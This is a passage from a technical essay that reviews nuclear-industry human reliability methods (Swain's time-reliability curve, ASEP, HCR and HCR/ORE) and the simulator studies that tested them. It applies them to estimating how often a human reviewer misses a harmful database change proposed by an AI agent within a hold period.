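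The Handbook as a whole had more scrutiny than this might suggest. In *Research Information Letter No. 140* (1984), Minogue recommended it to the regulator's licensing staff on behalf of the research office that had paid for it. He says the project took six years and drew on more than 300 sources. After the 1980 draft came out, 29 specialists from the United States, Europe, South Africa and Japan tried it on sample problems. Thirteen European experts formally reviewed it, and about 60 others commented informally. Analysts had also used the draft in at least 28 risk assessments.

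Very little of this testing supports the diagnosis curve, because the draft the reviewers used did not list a diagnosis model. They were mainly judging THERP's treatment of procedures, displays and valves. Minogue recommended caution. He described the error probabilities as mostly derived data, some extrapolated from weapons development, the space programme and oil refining, and some only the authors' judgement. He worried that users would assume the figures were more precise than they were.

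### The shortened procedure of 1987

THERP takes time and specialist knowledge. Swain's *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program* (1987) presents a shorter version, known as ASEP, that general systems analysts can use with little help from human reliability experts. It has separate procedures for tasks before and after an accident starts, each with a screening and a nominal version. Four analysts tried it at four nuclear plants before publication, which led mostly to fuller explanations and tighter definitions.

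ASEP kept a time-reliability curve at the centre of its treatment of diagnosis. It changed the work around the curve, giving the analyst a self-contained routine:

1. Work out the time window, which ASEP calls the allowable diagnosis time.
2. Read the probability of a failed diagnosis from the curve at that time.
3. Adjust it for a few performance-shaping factors.
4. Estimate the probability of an error in carrying out the response, and add it to the diagnosis probability.

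With the illustrative 1% chance of botching the cancellation, the database reviewer's total failure probability is 11%. The formula that Weston and colleagues use gives 10.9%.

Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, credit ASEP with being easy to use and trace. Another analyst can generally see how much time the first one allowed and how each factor affected the answer, which would help a company that has to justify its hold period to an auditor. The stated justification for ASEP's simplifications is that they should make the estimates too high more often than too low.

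In two sets of simulator trials, teams of analysts used ASEP to predict how often real crews would fail particular tasks, and independent assessors compared the predictions with the results. In scenarios involving a burst steam generator tube, one team gave the hardest task a failure probability of 2.5%, but all seven crews that faced it failed. The team gave the same probability to another task, which two of fourteen crews failed.

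These estimates were too low because the team had left out the diagnosis curve. The crews had to keep assessing the situation and revising their plans while they followed their emergency procedures, but the team assumed they had no more diagnosing to do by then and counted only errors in carrying out the steps. Liao and colleagues blame the method for giving too little guidance on when to include diagnosis. A company could make the same mistake by giving its reviewers a checklist and assuming that they only have to follow it, when they still have to work out the answers to questions such as "does this change affect live customer data?"

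When the team did include diagnosis, in scenarios where the plant lost its supply of feedwater, its estimates tended to be too high. It predicted a failure probability of 31% for a task that none of seven crews failed. Liao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a cautious estimate of the diagnosis time combined with the curve. Caution at several steps multiplies, so an analyst who assumes the slowest notification, the longest queue and the upper bound for the database reviewer may reject a hold period that works. It is better to estimate the times realistically and put the caution in one place, where others can see it.

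An earlier study, *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995), also examined whether ASEP was conservative, using results from operators' simulator examinations. It looked at the steps after diagnosis, so it does not test the curve.

### When the curve is enough

Despite its thin basis, Swain's curve came into common use. Kelly and Boring call THERP historically the most widely used method and say it does at least as well in validation as any other. They also describe a later method, SPAR-H, whose values derive from THERP. SPAR-H starts with a diagnosis failure probability of 0.01, multiplies it by 10 if time is barely adequate, and by 0.1 or 0.01 if there is time to spare. The possible results are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the same four values that Swain's nominal curve passes through between 10 and 60 minutes.

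The agreement is not independent confirmation, since one method borrowed from the other. The numbers also mean slightly different things, because SPAR-H treats its probabilities as means and compares the time available with the time the task normally needs. SPAR-H lowers the failure probability for extra time only when more than 30 minutes are available, so a database reviewer with a 10-minute window would not get that reduction, however simple the change.

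The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) reviews ten methods and tools, including THERP and ASEP. It reportedly casts doubt on the curves' validity beyond about 60 minutes. More generally, a simple time-reliability curve treats time as a stand-in for every cause of failure, and the review warns against using such a curve by itself in an analysis meant to examine those causes.

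A rough reading of the curve is enough to tell whether a 10-minute window is hopeless, marginal or comfortable. For reviewers without practice, it is between marginal and hopeless. But if reviewers are missing harmful changes, the only remedy the company can draw from the curve is more time, when the real cause might be a confusing display of the change or a reviewer who does not know which tables hold customer records. Liao and colleagues similarly found that ASEP offered little insight into how to reduce errors.

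The curve is also the same for every diagnosis. Training can move the failure probability up or down within the curve's bounds, but the starting point at 10 minutes is 10% whether a change deletes a whole table or alters who can read it. The second change may take a reviewer far longer to understand.

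## The human cognitive reliability model and the simulator experiments that revised it

On Swain's curve, a reviewer with 10 minutes has the same chance of running out of time whatever the change is. The human cognitive reliability model (HCR) accounts for differences between tasks by dividing the available time by the median time the task takes. If the median time to diagnose a deleted table is 2 minutes, a 10-minute window is five times the median. If the median for a change to access permissions is 8 minutes, the same window is only 1.25 times the median, and the reviewer is much more likely to run out of time.

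G. W. Hannaman, Anthony Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic published the model in 1984. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, then tested it on crews in simulators. EPRI kept the scaling by median time, but the tests did not support the model's separate curves for different kinds of behaviour or its adjustments for experience, stress and equipment. An analyst today should use the revised formula, HCR/ORE. The original is worth understanding because its adjustments are the ones a company would naturally want to make for its own reviewers.

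### The 1984 model

An analyst using the 1984 model follows four steps:

1. Estimate the median response time for the task under ordinary conditions.
2. Adjust it for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of their displays and controls.
3. Divide the time window by the adjusted median. The result is the normalised time.
4. Decide what type of behaviour the task requires, and read the failure probability from the curve for that type.

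The types come from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control industrial plants. Skill-based behaviour is so well practised that it needs little conscious thought. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a procedure or remembered rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. A database reviewer who has drilled on table deletions and cancels them on sight is using a skill, and one who works through a checklist is following rules. A reviewer who traces how an unusual permission change would affect six other services is using knowledge.

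EPRI paid close attention to these ideas after Three Mile Island. It wanted to know how much of operators' behaviour depended on experience and good procedures, according to *P-203*, a training course for the US regulator (Boring and Gertman, 2016). Weston and colleagues describe another model from the same period that, like HCR, had a curve for each of Rasmussen's types. Its curves were drawn largely from expert opinion.

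The HCR curves are Weibull distributions, which engineers often use for the time until a component fails. If t is the time window and m the adjusted median, the probability of no response is

P = exp{−[(t/m − B) / A]^C}

whenever t/m is greater than B, and 1 otherwise. The offset B is the fraction of the median time that must pass before anyone responds. The scale A and the shape C control how quickly the curve falls after that. The last column of the table applies the formula to the database reviewer, with a 10-minute window and an assumed median of 4 minutes, which makes the normalised time 2.5.

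| Behaviour | Scale A | Shape C | Offset B | No response after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.003 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

These parameters are in common use, but anyone preparing a formal analysis should check them and the adjustments below against the original 1984 report. In one simple check, each curve correctly gives a probability of 50% when the window equals the median.

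The adjustments multiply the ordinary median by three factors:

m = ordinary median × (1 + K1) × (1 + K2) × (1 + K3)

K1 depends on the operator's experience and is −0.22 for an expert, 0 for an operator with average training and 0.44 for a novice. K2 depends on stress and rises from 0 in normal active work to 0.28 in a potential emergency and 0.44 in a grave one. It is also 0.28 when so little is happening that operators stop paying attention, which may also happen to people who approve harmless changes all day. K3 depends on the quality of the displays and controls and ranges from −0.22 for an excellent interface to 0.92 for an extremely poor one.

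If the database reviewer is a novice, the median rises from 4 minutes to 5.8, and the rule-based curve gives a failure probability of 17% instead of 6%. For an expert, the median falls to 3.1 minutes and the failure probability to 2.4%. If all three conditions are at their worst, the median rises to about 16 minutes, and fewer than half of reviewers would finish within the 10-minute window.

A change that arrives behind two others leaves the reviewer 2 minutes, which is half the median response time. Because of the offset, the curves for all three types of behaviour give a failure probability of 1 for a window that short, although some reviewers would probably respond in time.

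### Choosing between the curves

In the database case, switching from the skill-based curve to the knowledge-based one raises the failure probability 47-fold, from about 0.26% to 12%. The window and the median stay the same, so the entire difference comes from the analyst's opinion of what kind of thinking the task requires.

Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, timed operators responding to an abnormal event on a full-scale plant simulator. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the type of behaviour the analyst selected, which the model left to judgement. Dolby also questioned the recommended ways of estimating the median response time, especially when an analyst applies a simulator median to a real plant. Operators in the study thought they behaved differently in the two settings.

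The LaSalle study gives a further reason to distrust the classification, because its difficulty ratings bore little or no relation to how long crews took. Rating difficulty requires a judgement about what operators are thinking, similar to the one needed to pick one of Rasmussen's types.

The types are still a popular way to describe behaviour. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) studies how time pressure and training make people switch between them. A reviewer could easily switch within a single review, starting on a checklist and abandoning it when a change does something the checklist doesn't cover. But the 1984 model requires the analyst to pick one curve for the whole diagnosis.

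### EPRI's simulator experiments

EPRI's Operator Reliability Experiments tested the model on a much larger scale in the late 1980s. Kohlhepp (2005) writes in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments* that the project aimed to collect data on how real crews respond in full-scale simulators and to find out whether the HCR model was valid. The crews worked through 40 accident scenarios.

Boring and Gertman list three plants with boiling-water reactors and three with pressurised-water reactors. Six utilities took part. The researchers observed 117 human interactions, or responses that a scenario called for, and gathered more than 1,000 data points. If each data point is one crew's response, that is about nine crews per interaction, which is enough for a rough estimate of the median but provides very little information about the slowest one crew in a hundred.

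Moieni, Spurgin and Singh (1994), in *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II*, describe the data collection. Spurgin was one of the 1984 model's developers. The original method took so much labour that EPRI automated it with a program called OPERAS, which logged data directly from the simulator, including plant conditions such as temperature and pressure and the times of simulated faults, alarms and operators' actions. Observers noted how accurately and completely the crews acted, and crews explained their difficulties in a debriefing. To draw a time-reliability curve, an analyst collects the times crews took to respond to the same cue, sorts them, and plots the share of crews that had not yet responded at each moment. With nine crews, the curve starts at 1 and drops by 1/9 each time another crew responds.

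The observers' notes mattered because a slow crew and a misdirected one can have the same timings. In one example from Moieni and colleagues, an error in a plant's written procedure prevented 14 or 15 crews from restoring the main feedwater supply. The utility later corrected the procedure and explained the reasoning behind it to staff. More time would not have helped those crews while they followed the faulty procedure. A company could make the same mistake by giving its reviewers a checklist that sends them to the wrong copy of the database.

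The experiments supported a strong relationship between time and response when time was short. They also produced a new explanation for why response times vary more on some tasks than on others. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 review of methods reports that this variation depended on the timing of the alarms and indications relative to when the crew had to act. It also differed between the two reactor types.

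In the test, the researchers could not verify the assumptions behind four parts of the 1984 model: the separate curves for skill, rules and knowledge, and the adjustments for operator experience, stress and interface quality. EPRI dropped all four from the revised method, and the regulator's reviewers concluded that using the original model is "not defensible".

Stress and bad displays may still affect response time. EPRI's researchers concluded that conditions specific to a plant could matter, particularly for the median, but they could not confirm the model's adjustments for those conditions. The adjustments would have been difficult to test thoroughly with trained crews who knew they were in a simulator. The revised method assumes that response times measured at a plant already reflect its conditions. If the company times its reviewers on the display they normally use, the measured median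 already includes any delay the display causes, so adding the 1984 penalty for a poor interface would count that delay twice.

### The revised formula

The new method took the first half of its name from the model and the second half from the experiments. EPRI published HCR/ORE in 1992. It replaces the three Weibull curves with a single lognormal formula:

P = 1 − Φ[ln(Tw/T50) / sigma]

This is the lognormal curve from the LaSalle study, where Tw is the time window, T50 is the median response time, and sigma is now in natural logarithms.

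Suppose the database reviewer has a 10-minute window, a median review time of 4 minutes and a sigma of 0.6. The window is 2.5 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, which divided by 0.6 gives 1.53. In a standard normal distribution, 93.7% of values fall below 1.53, so the reviewer has about a 0.063 probability of running out of time. If the agent proposes twenty harmful changes a year, the company should expect one or two to go live for this reason, compared with two under Swain's nominal value of 0.1.

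With a 2-minute window, the probability of non-response is 88%. If half of the changes have 10 minutes and half have 2, the average is 47%, slightly above the 30% to 44% from Swain's curve. When a change runs immediately and the reviewer has 2 seconds, the probability is almost 100%.

The advantage over Swain's curve appears when changes differ in difficulty. With the same sigma and a 10-minute window, the failure probability is 0.4% for a deleted table with a median response time of 2 minutes and 36% for a permission change with a median of 8 minutes. A company with these estimates could hold permission changes longer without delaying other changes.

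The analyst still has to add the probability of a slip in carrying out the response. According to the regulator's review, EPRI's report takes slip probabilities from simulator data collected when crews had less training. It therefore recommends dividing values of 0.01 to 0.03 by five, unless a problem such as bad labelling makes a slip more likely. For the database reviewer, this would give a slip probability of 0.002 to 0.006 and raise the total from 6.3% to at most 7%. Like the earlier curves, the formula does not account for a reviewer who answers in time but has misunderstood the change.

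### How the cue affects sigma

EPRI grouped tasks by what the crew sees and when it has to act. In an immediate response, an alarm or reading appears and the crew should act at once. In a delayed response, the crew gets a warning cue but should wait for a second cue before acting. In a trending response, the crew sees a reading moving in the wrong direction and has to act before it reaches a limit, for example by restoring the water supply before the level falls too far. Boring and Gertman note that EPRI described two further types but collected no data for them, and that it is unclear how well the first three cover all crew tasks.

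The table gives the sigmas that Boring and Gertman list for each type. The final column shows the probability of non-response for the database's 10-minute window and 4-minute median, with the results for the lower and upper sigmas in brackets.

| Reactor type and response | Average sigma | Lower and upper bounds | No response after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, immediate | 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 9.5% (1.1% to 18%) |
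| Boiling-water, delayed | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.96 | 5.7% (0.0002% to 17%) |
| Boiling-water, trending | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 11% (6.0% to 16%) |
| Pressurised-water, immediate | 0.57 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 5.4% (0.02% to 15%) |
| Pressurised-water, delayed | 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.69 | 0.8% (almost 0 to 9.2%) |
| Pressurised-water, trending | 0.77 | not given | 12% |

Delayed responses have the smallest average sigma in both kinds of reactor, plausibly because crews have already worked out what to do and are all waiting for the same signal. Trending responses have the largest, perhaps because each crew must decide for itself when a reading has worsened enough to require action.

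The same distinctions apply to database work. A notification that a change is waiting calls for an immediate response. If the reviewer reads the change but waits for a test result before deciding, the response is delayed. A reviewer who watches a long data migration and has to stop it before the disk fills up is making a trending response. Reviewers will probably differ more in when they step in in these cases.

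The held change best fits the immediate type, which Boring and Gertman also recommend as the starting point when an analyst is unsure. The assumed sigma of 0.6 lies between the two averages for that type, so it is a reasonable placeholder. But those averages come from crews responding to reactor alarms, and nobody has measured whether reviewers of AI changes vary to the same degree.

The published figures do not cover every case, even among reactor crews. At LaSalle, a boiling-water plant, the crews' sigma for overriding an automatic system was about 1.2 in natural logarithms, which is above the highest upper bound in the table for boiling-water reactors. If an analyst used EPRI's average sigma of 0.70 for the override, the estimated chance of no diagnosis after 20 minutes would be under 1%, compared with 8% from the curve fitted to the crews' own times.

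Kohlhepp writes that a large sigma may indicate a difficult diagnosis or crews that use different strategies. If the company finds that some reviewers read the code first while others first check which tables it touches, a shared procedure might reduce sigma. Cutting it from 0.6 to 0.4 would lower the failure probability at 10 minutes from 6.3% to 1.1%. Reviewers would have to cut their median time from 4 minutes to about 2.5 to get the same benefit from faster reading alone.

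### Obtaining the median and sigma

According to the regulator's review, EPRI's report gives three ways to obtain the median and sigma. The recommended way is to run enough of the plant's own crews through the scenario in a simulator and calculate both parameters from their times. If that is not possible, the analyst can ask operators to estimate the median and the range of likely times. The last option is to use data from similar events in EPRI's experiments. EPRI prefers the first two because data from its experiments may not reflect local conditions that affect the median.

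According to the regulator's review, the first option is clearly the best, but plants are unlikely to use it enough. An accident can unfold in many ways, and few plants can spare the simulator time and crews to cover them. The analyst then has to apply results from a few runs to actions in other situations. The review says that people checking an analysis should ask whether several crews took part, whether they faced variations of the scenario, and what justifies extending the results to cases nobody simulated.

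Asking operators is cheaper but less reliable. Kohlhepp observes that experts' timing estimates often turn out to be wrong in simulator trials. Crews struggle with scenarios that experts expected to be routine, and sometimes complete complicated ones without an error. EPRI's report concedes that, except for a few prompt actions, crews are unlikely to know how long they would take. It suggests asking them at what pressure or water level they would act, then calculating when the plant would reach it. The regulator's review objects that this ignores other features of the accident that might affect the decision. The technique could work for a reviewer watching a disk fill up during a migration, but not for one reading a held change, which stays the same throughout the review.

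Errors in the median matter as much as errors in sigma. If the reviewers' true median is 5 minutes instead of 4, the failure probability at 10 minutes is 12% instead of 6.3%. With a median of 6 minutes, it is 20%. The window may also be wrong, and according to the regulator's review, HCR/ORE has no way to account for such errors. If slow notification and cancellation leave the reviewer only 7 of the 10 minutes, the failure probability is 18% even when the 4-minute median is correct.

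Kohlhepp explains that EPRI's software for analysts, the HRA Calculator, selects sigma with a decision tree covering procedures, training and stress instead of using the published table. Stress and training had failed as adjustments in the 1984 model, but this doesn't necessarily rule out an effect on sigma, because stress could make crews' times more varied without changing the median. When the window is long, a different answer about stress alone can alter the result considerably. Kohlhepp warns more generally that in methods of this kind a small change to an input can sometimes shift the final probability by several orders of magnitude.

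An analyst with only a rough median can start with EPRI's screening curve, which is designed to overestimate failure and includes slips in carrying out the response. It gives a failure probability of 0.5 when the window is twice the median, 0.1 at four times and 0.01 at ten times. The database window is 2.5 times the median, which gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on how the analyst interpolates. Reaching 0.1 would take a 16-minute window, and reaching 0.01 would take 40 minutes. The curve goes no lower than 0.01, so a longer hold brings no further credit until the company has done a detailed analysis.

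A second screening option lets the analyst depart from this curve. The analyst assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to 0.5 under conditions such as little training, competing tasks or a subtle fault that resembles a familiar event. A harmful change that looks like routine maintenance would belong in this group. Under very favourable conditions, the probability is between one in a million and one in 10,000. In its review, the regulator considers this option prone to optimism because an analyst can obtain a very low probability with little work. It advises people checking an analysis to look for evidence supporting any screening value below 0.1.

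### Estimates for long windows

Sigma has a modest effect near the median and a very large one far from it. The table keeps the median at 4 minutes.

| Time window | Sigma 0.4 | Sigma 0.6 | Sigma 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 minutes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 minutes | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 20 minutes | 0.00003 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 30 minutes | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

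At 30 minutes, raising sigma from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the failure probability by about 25,000. Both sigma values lie within EPRI's published bounds for immediate responses, so an analyst could defend either one.

More data would narrow the range, but a small sample leaves it very wide. Suppose the company times nine reviewers, about the average number of crews per interaction in EPRI's experiments, and calculates a sigma of 0.6. If response times are lognormal, the 95% confidence interval for sigma runs from about 0.41 to 1.15. Even if the median is exactly right, the failure probability could then be anywhere from 1% to 21% at 10 minutes, and from about 3 in 10 million to 4% at 30 minutes. The formula's 30-minute result of 0.0004 is within that range, but with only nine reviews the company can't rule out a figure a hundred times higher.

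The shape of the curve is uncertain too. At 10 minutes, HCR/ORE with a sigma of 0.6 and the old rule-based curve almost agree, at 6.3% and 6.0%. By 30 minutes, the rule-based curve gives about 0.01%, roughly a third of the HCR/ORE figure, while the knowledge-based curve gives 0.3%. The skill-based curve gives about 2 in 10 trillion, which is not credible for a person who may have stepped away.

EPRI reported that lognormal curves fitted its data "reasonably well". The data were proprietary, so the regulator's reviewers could not check this, and they asked for a fuller explanation because the method depends heavily on the fit. Even a reasonable fit would not show that the curves are accurate for long windows. Most recorded times in such a sample lie near the median, so a curve can match them closely and still be badly wrong about the slowest responses.

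The review does credit HCR/ORE with using evidence from crews and being easy to apply and trace once the analyst has the two parameters. As with Swain's curve, it advises against relying on the formula alone, because response times don't show why a crew was slow. The method also gives no guidance on adjusting simulator results for the stress of a real emergency. The review suggests varying the inputs to see whether an action matters enough to justify a more detailed method.

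EPRI warns in its report that extending the lognormal curve to long windows could be "extremely optimistic". For those cases it provides a second method, cause-based decision trees, in which the analyst estimates the probability of failure from what could mislead the crew rather than from the time available. A 10-minute hold with a 4-minute median is within the range where HCR/ORE is useful. If the company extended the hold to half an hour, it would need the second method as well, because misreading the change would then be a greater danger than not finishing the review in time.

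## How the curves compare with recorded crew performance

Recorded diagnosis times give Swain's curve some support between about 10 and 20 minutes. Beyond that, the failure rates it predicts are too low to check in simulator studies. But crews given half an hour or more have failed in large numbers on some tasks, usually because they misread the event or had no good way to recognise it.

Before comparing a curve with data, an analyst has to check that both measure the same interval. A diagnosis curve covers the time from the alarm until the crew knows what is wrong and what to do about it. In some of the best-known data, the measured interval ends earlier.

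### Oak Ridge's simulator exercises

In 1980 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began timing operators to see whether the margins in the draft standard N660 were long enough. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports the exercises for boiling-water reactors. Twenty-four groups of four or five people, nearly all licensed operators, came from three utilities for refresher training. They faced up to ten simulated malfunctions without knowing which was coming. The simulator's computer checked the position of every switch four times a second.

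Timing usually started at an alarm and stopped when any operator took the first significant action that the procedures called for. The table shows five of the ten malfunctions, with sigma calculated from the other two columns.

| Malfunction | Median time to first action | 95th percentile | Sigma (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel element damage | 6.9 s | 21.5 s | 0.69 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 6.9 s | 56 s | 1.28 |
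| Feedwater pump trip | 10.1 s | 54 s | 1.02 |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 s | 321 s | 0.89 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 386 s | 0.45 |

Lognormal curves fitted the times well. A statistical test found no significant departure for any malfunction, but with only about 20 recorded times per malfunction, it could have detected only a large departure. The sigmas vary widely, so their range includes the 0.6 assumed for the database reviewer but also values that would give very different answers.

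Swain's curve seems far too pessimistic when compared with the 217 recorded response times, but those times measure how quickly operators first acted rather than how quickly they diagnosed the event. The slowest response took 6 minutes and 25 seconds, whereas the curve would have about 22 of them still unfinished at 10 minutes. Beare and colleagues note that operators often respond to symptoms before they have worked out the event, and that they had memorised the first steps for many alarms. The researchers had wanted an observer to write down when each group recognised the malfunction, but gave up because nobody could reliably follow four people at once. A company that timed how quickly its reviewers opened a held change would have the same problem, because the times would be short and would be a poor measure of how long reviewers need to understand the change.

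The comparison is also not fully independent. According to *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room* (Jung and Lee, 2019), the experts behind Swain's curve drew on simulator data from Oak Ridge and from General Physics, the company that ran Oak Ridge's exercises.

The N660 draft allowed more time for rarer and more severe events, but in the exercises the one malfunction in the rarest class, fuel element damage, had the shortest 95th percentile of all, at 22 seconds where the draft allowed 20 minutes. Two malfunctions in the most common class exceeded their 5-minute margin. Three events from the rarer classes are too few to settle whether such events take longer, but Beare and colleagues found that the clarity of the indications explained the response times better than severity did. When a relief valve failed, for example, an operator had to leave the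 main control boards to read a temperature recorder on a back panel, and the 95th percentile was almost six minutes. A database reviewer who has to open another tool to see which tables a change affects would face a similar delay.

Beare and colleagues also warn against applying their times to individuals, because the clock stopped when the fastest member of the group acted. If four people work independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them is faster than average. For example, if individual response times have a sigma of 0.6 and the first of the four to respond takes a median of 4 minutes, one of them working alone would take a median of about 7 minutes.

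### Simulator times and real events

Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Eight of the Oak Ridge groups reacted to a feedwater fault before its alarm sounded at about eight seconds. Beare and colleagues doubted that operators on an ordinary shift would react before the alarm as often.

Oak Ridge therefore tried to calibrate its simulator times against records of similar events at working plants. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) summarises the results. Experienced operators of boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field, and their times varied less. For relatively inexperienced operators of pressurised-water reactors, simulator times were as long as field times or longer. When the researchers later used field records from the plant whose control room the simulator copied, the two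 sets of times were more alike. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

Much of the difficulty came from the field records. Few incident reports had a usable chronology. Plant staff filled in many logs by hand, often some time after the event, and typically rounded times to the nearest minute. These logs cannot show a ten-second response, so some of the sixfold gap may come from the record-keeping.

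The calibration therefore gives no single factor for converting simulator times into real ones, and the choice of factor greatly affects the estimated chance of running out of time. The database reviewer's 6.3% chance of running out of time in a 10-minute window is based on a median of 4 minutes. If that median came from a drill and reviewers took six times as long in ordinary work, the chance would be 93%.

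Krois and Haas also report that operators omitted about 5% of required actions across the Oak Ridge experiments. They found no apparent relationship between error rates and response times, so a crew's speed did not indicate how likely it was to make mistakes.

### Counting failures when there are no times

Many training records show only whether an operator passed or failed. An analyst can still test a method against them by adding up its predicted failure probabilities and comparing the total with the number of failures. Gore and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, did this for ASEP, the shortened version of Swain's procedure, to see whether its estimates were as conservative as Swain had intended.

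The data came from simulator examinations that licensed operators took in 1991 and 1992. Examiners had graded individuals on 4,071 critical tasks, and the operators had failed 45. Four experienced examiners, working with a human reliability analyst, applied ASEP to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all the failed ones. When scaled up to the full set, the results predicted 89.4 failures, with a standard deviation of about 9. ASEP therefore overestimated failure by a factor of about two on average, and the actual number was nearly five standard deviations below the prediction. Allowing for the sampling, the true factor could be from 1.2 to 4.

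The overestimate was concentrated in the tasks that ASEP rated as most likely to fail:

| ASEP's estimate for the task | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.2% | 29.9 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 2.2% to 4.2% | 27.2 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 4.9% to 19% | 32.4 | 4 | 8.1 |

Operators failed about 0.9% of the tasks in both the top and bottom groups, although ASEP's average estimate of the failure probability was about seven times as high for the top group. Gore and colleagues were reasonably confident that ASEP's estimates had some relation to the true probabilities. But 45 failures were too few to derive a correction, so an analyst cannot just halve ASEP's figures.

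The examiners rarely needed ASEP's diagnosis table. The grades were for individuals, so a task counted as failed if a colleague had to correct it. ASEP gave the database reviewer an 11% chance of failure, but the examination results are relevant only to the 1% chance of botching the cancellation, where ASEP's bias was small.

### A curve from a digital control room

The most direct check on Swain's curve comes from South Korea. Analysts there had used the curve in the risk assessment for Shinkori unit 3, the first reactor of its design with a fully digital control room. Swain drew it decades earlier for American crews reading analogue dials, and it was unclear whether it still applied.

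Jung and Lee used records from the training simulator of a plant with a digital control room. Twelve crews worked through eight scenarios containing 18 abnormal or emergency events, which produced 125 diagnosis times. Each diagnosis time covered noticing the signals, working out the situation and planning the response. This is much closer to what Swain's curve describes than Oak Ridge's first actions are.

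To turn the times into a curve, Jung and Lee sorted them from shortest to longest and calculated

P(response time > tᵢ) = 1 − i/(n + 1)

where tᵢ is the i-th shortest time and n is the number of times. Suppose four reviewers take 2, 3, 5 and 9 minutes. The estimated chance of still being at work is 0.8 after 2 minutes, 0.6 after 3, 0.4 after 5 and 0.2 after 9. Dividing by n instead of n + 1 would give 0 after 9 minutes, which would mean that nobody could ever be slower than the slowest person so far.

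Between 1 and 10 minutes, the Korean crews were more likely to still lack a diagnosis than Swain's median curve predicts, but less likely than his upper bound predicts. After 10 minutes, their curve was close to his median. A 10% chance of failure at 10 minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate for crews like these. For the database change with a 2-minute window, Swain's median gave a 50% to 77% chance of failure, and the Korean results suggest that this is too low.

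The combined curve hides a large difference between types of event. Of the 125 diagnosis times, 69 came from abnormal events and averaged 4.6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The other 56 came from emergencies, which involved a reactor shutdown, and averaged 9.1 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If both sets of times are roughly lognormal, about 5% of crews would still be diagnosing an abnormal event at 10 minutes, compared with about 32% for an emergency. Swain's curve gives 10% for both. Jung and Lee think emergency times varied relatively little because crews follow more formal procedures after a shutdown. A company that pooled its reviewers' times for table deletions and permission changes would likewise get a curve that fit neither type of review.

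The estimator also limits how low a probability the data can test. Its smallest value is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.008 for 125 recorded times. Swain's median falls below that at about 21 minutes, so the agreement after 10 minutes extends only to about that point. His values of 0.001 at 30 minutes and 0.0001 at an hour remain untested, and reaching them would need 999 and 9,999 recorded times, respectively.

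The points just above the limit are not much better, because each depends on one or two slow responses. Even at 10%, a sample of 125 independent times would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. These times were not fully independent, because 12 crews supplied about ten each.

The work has since led to a journal paper, *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2024), which addresses plants with up-to-date interfaces. Jung, Kim and Park note that analysts still widely use Swain's curve more than forty years after experts drew it. Their paper is a better starting point for borrowing a Korean curve than the short 2019 conference version.

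### Late diagnoses and wrong ones

A curve built from response times shows how long crews took to reach a diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, examined both the speed and the accuracy of diagnosis in 105 simulator records from 12 crews. After an unexpected shutdown, these crews check the state of the plant, then use a flowchart to identify the event and find the recovery procedure. The two steps took an average of 5.3 minutes when the plant lost all its feedwater and 10.4 minutes when too much steam was escaping.

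Jung found 15 unsafe acts during diagnosis. In 11, the crew misdiagnosed the situation, either by mistaking one event for another or by wrongly concluding that several had happened at once. In the other four, the crew was late, and the instructor stopped the exercise or stepped in.

| Event | Records | Misdiagnosis | Late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 49 | 6 | 2 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 31 | 3 | 1 |
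| Excessive steam demand | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Station blackout | 11 | 0 | 0 |

All 15 occurred in the three types of event that included complicated scenarios. The feedwater and blackout scenarios were simpler and had obvious symptoms.

These counts do not give a failure probability. Training sessions have time limits, and Jung cautions that an unsafe act is not the same as a failed diagnosis, because instructors intervened. Some crews might have corrected themselves if left to continue. The split between wrong and late also depends on the time limit, since a shorter one would have made more crews late. With only 15 cases, the true share of misdiagnoses could be anywhere from about 45% to 92% if the cases were independent.

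Even the low end of that range is a serious problem for a method based only on time. The estimates of 10% and 6.3% for the database reviewer count late reviews but not wrong ones. If reviewers failed in the same proportions as these crews, a longer hold would directly address 4 of every 15 failures.

### Crews that had enough time and still failed

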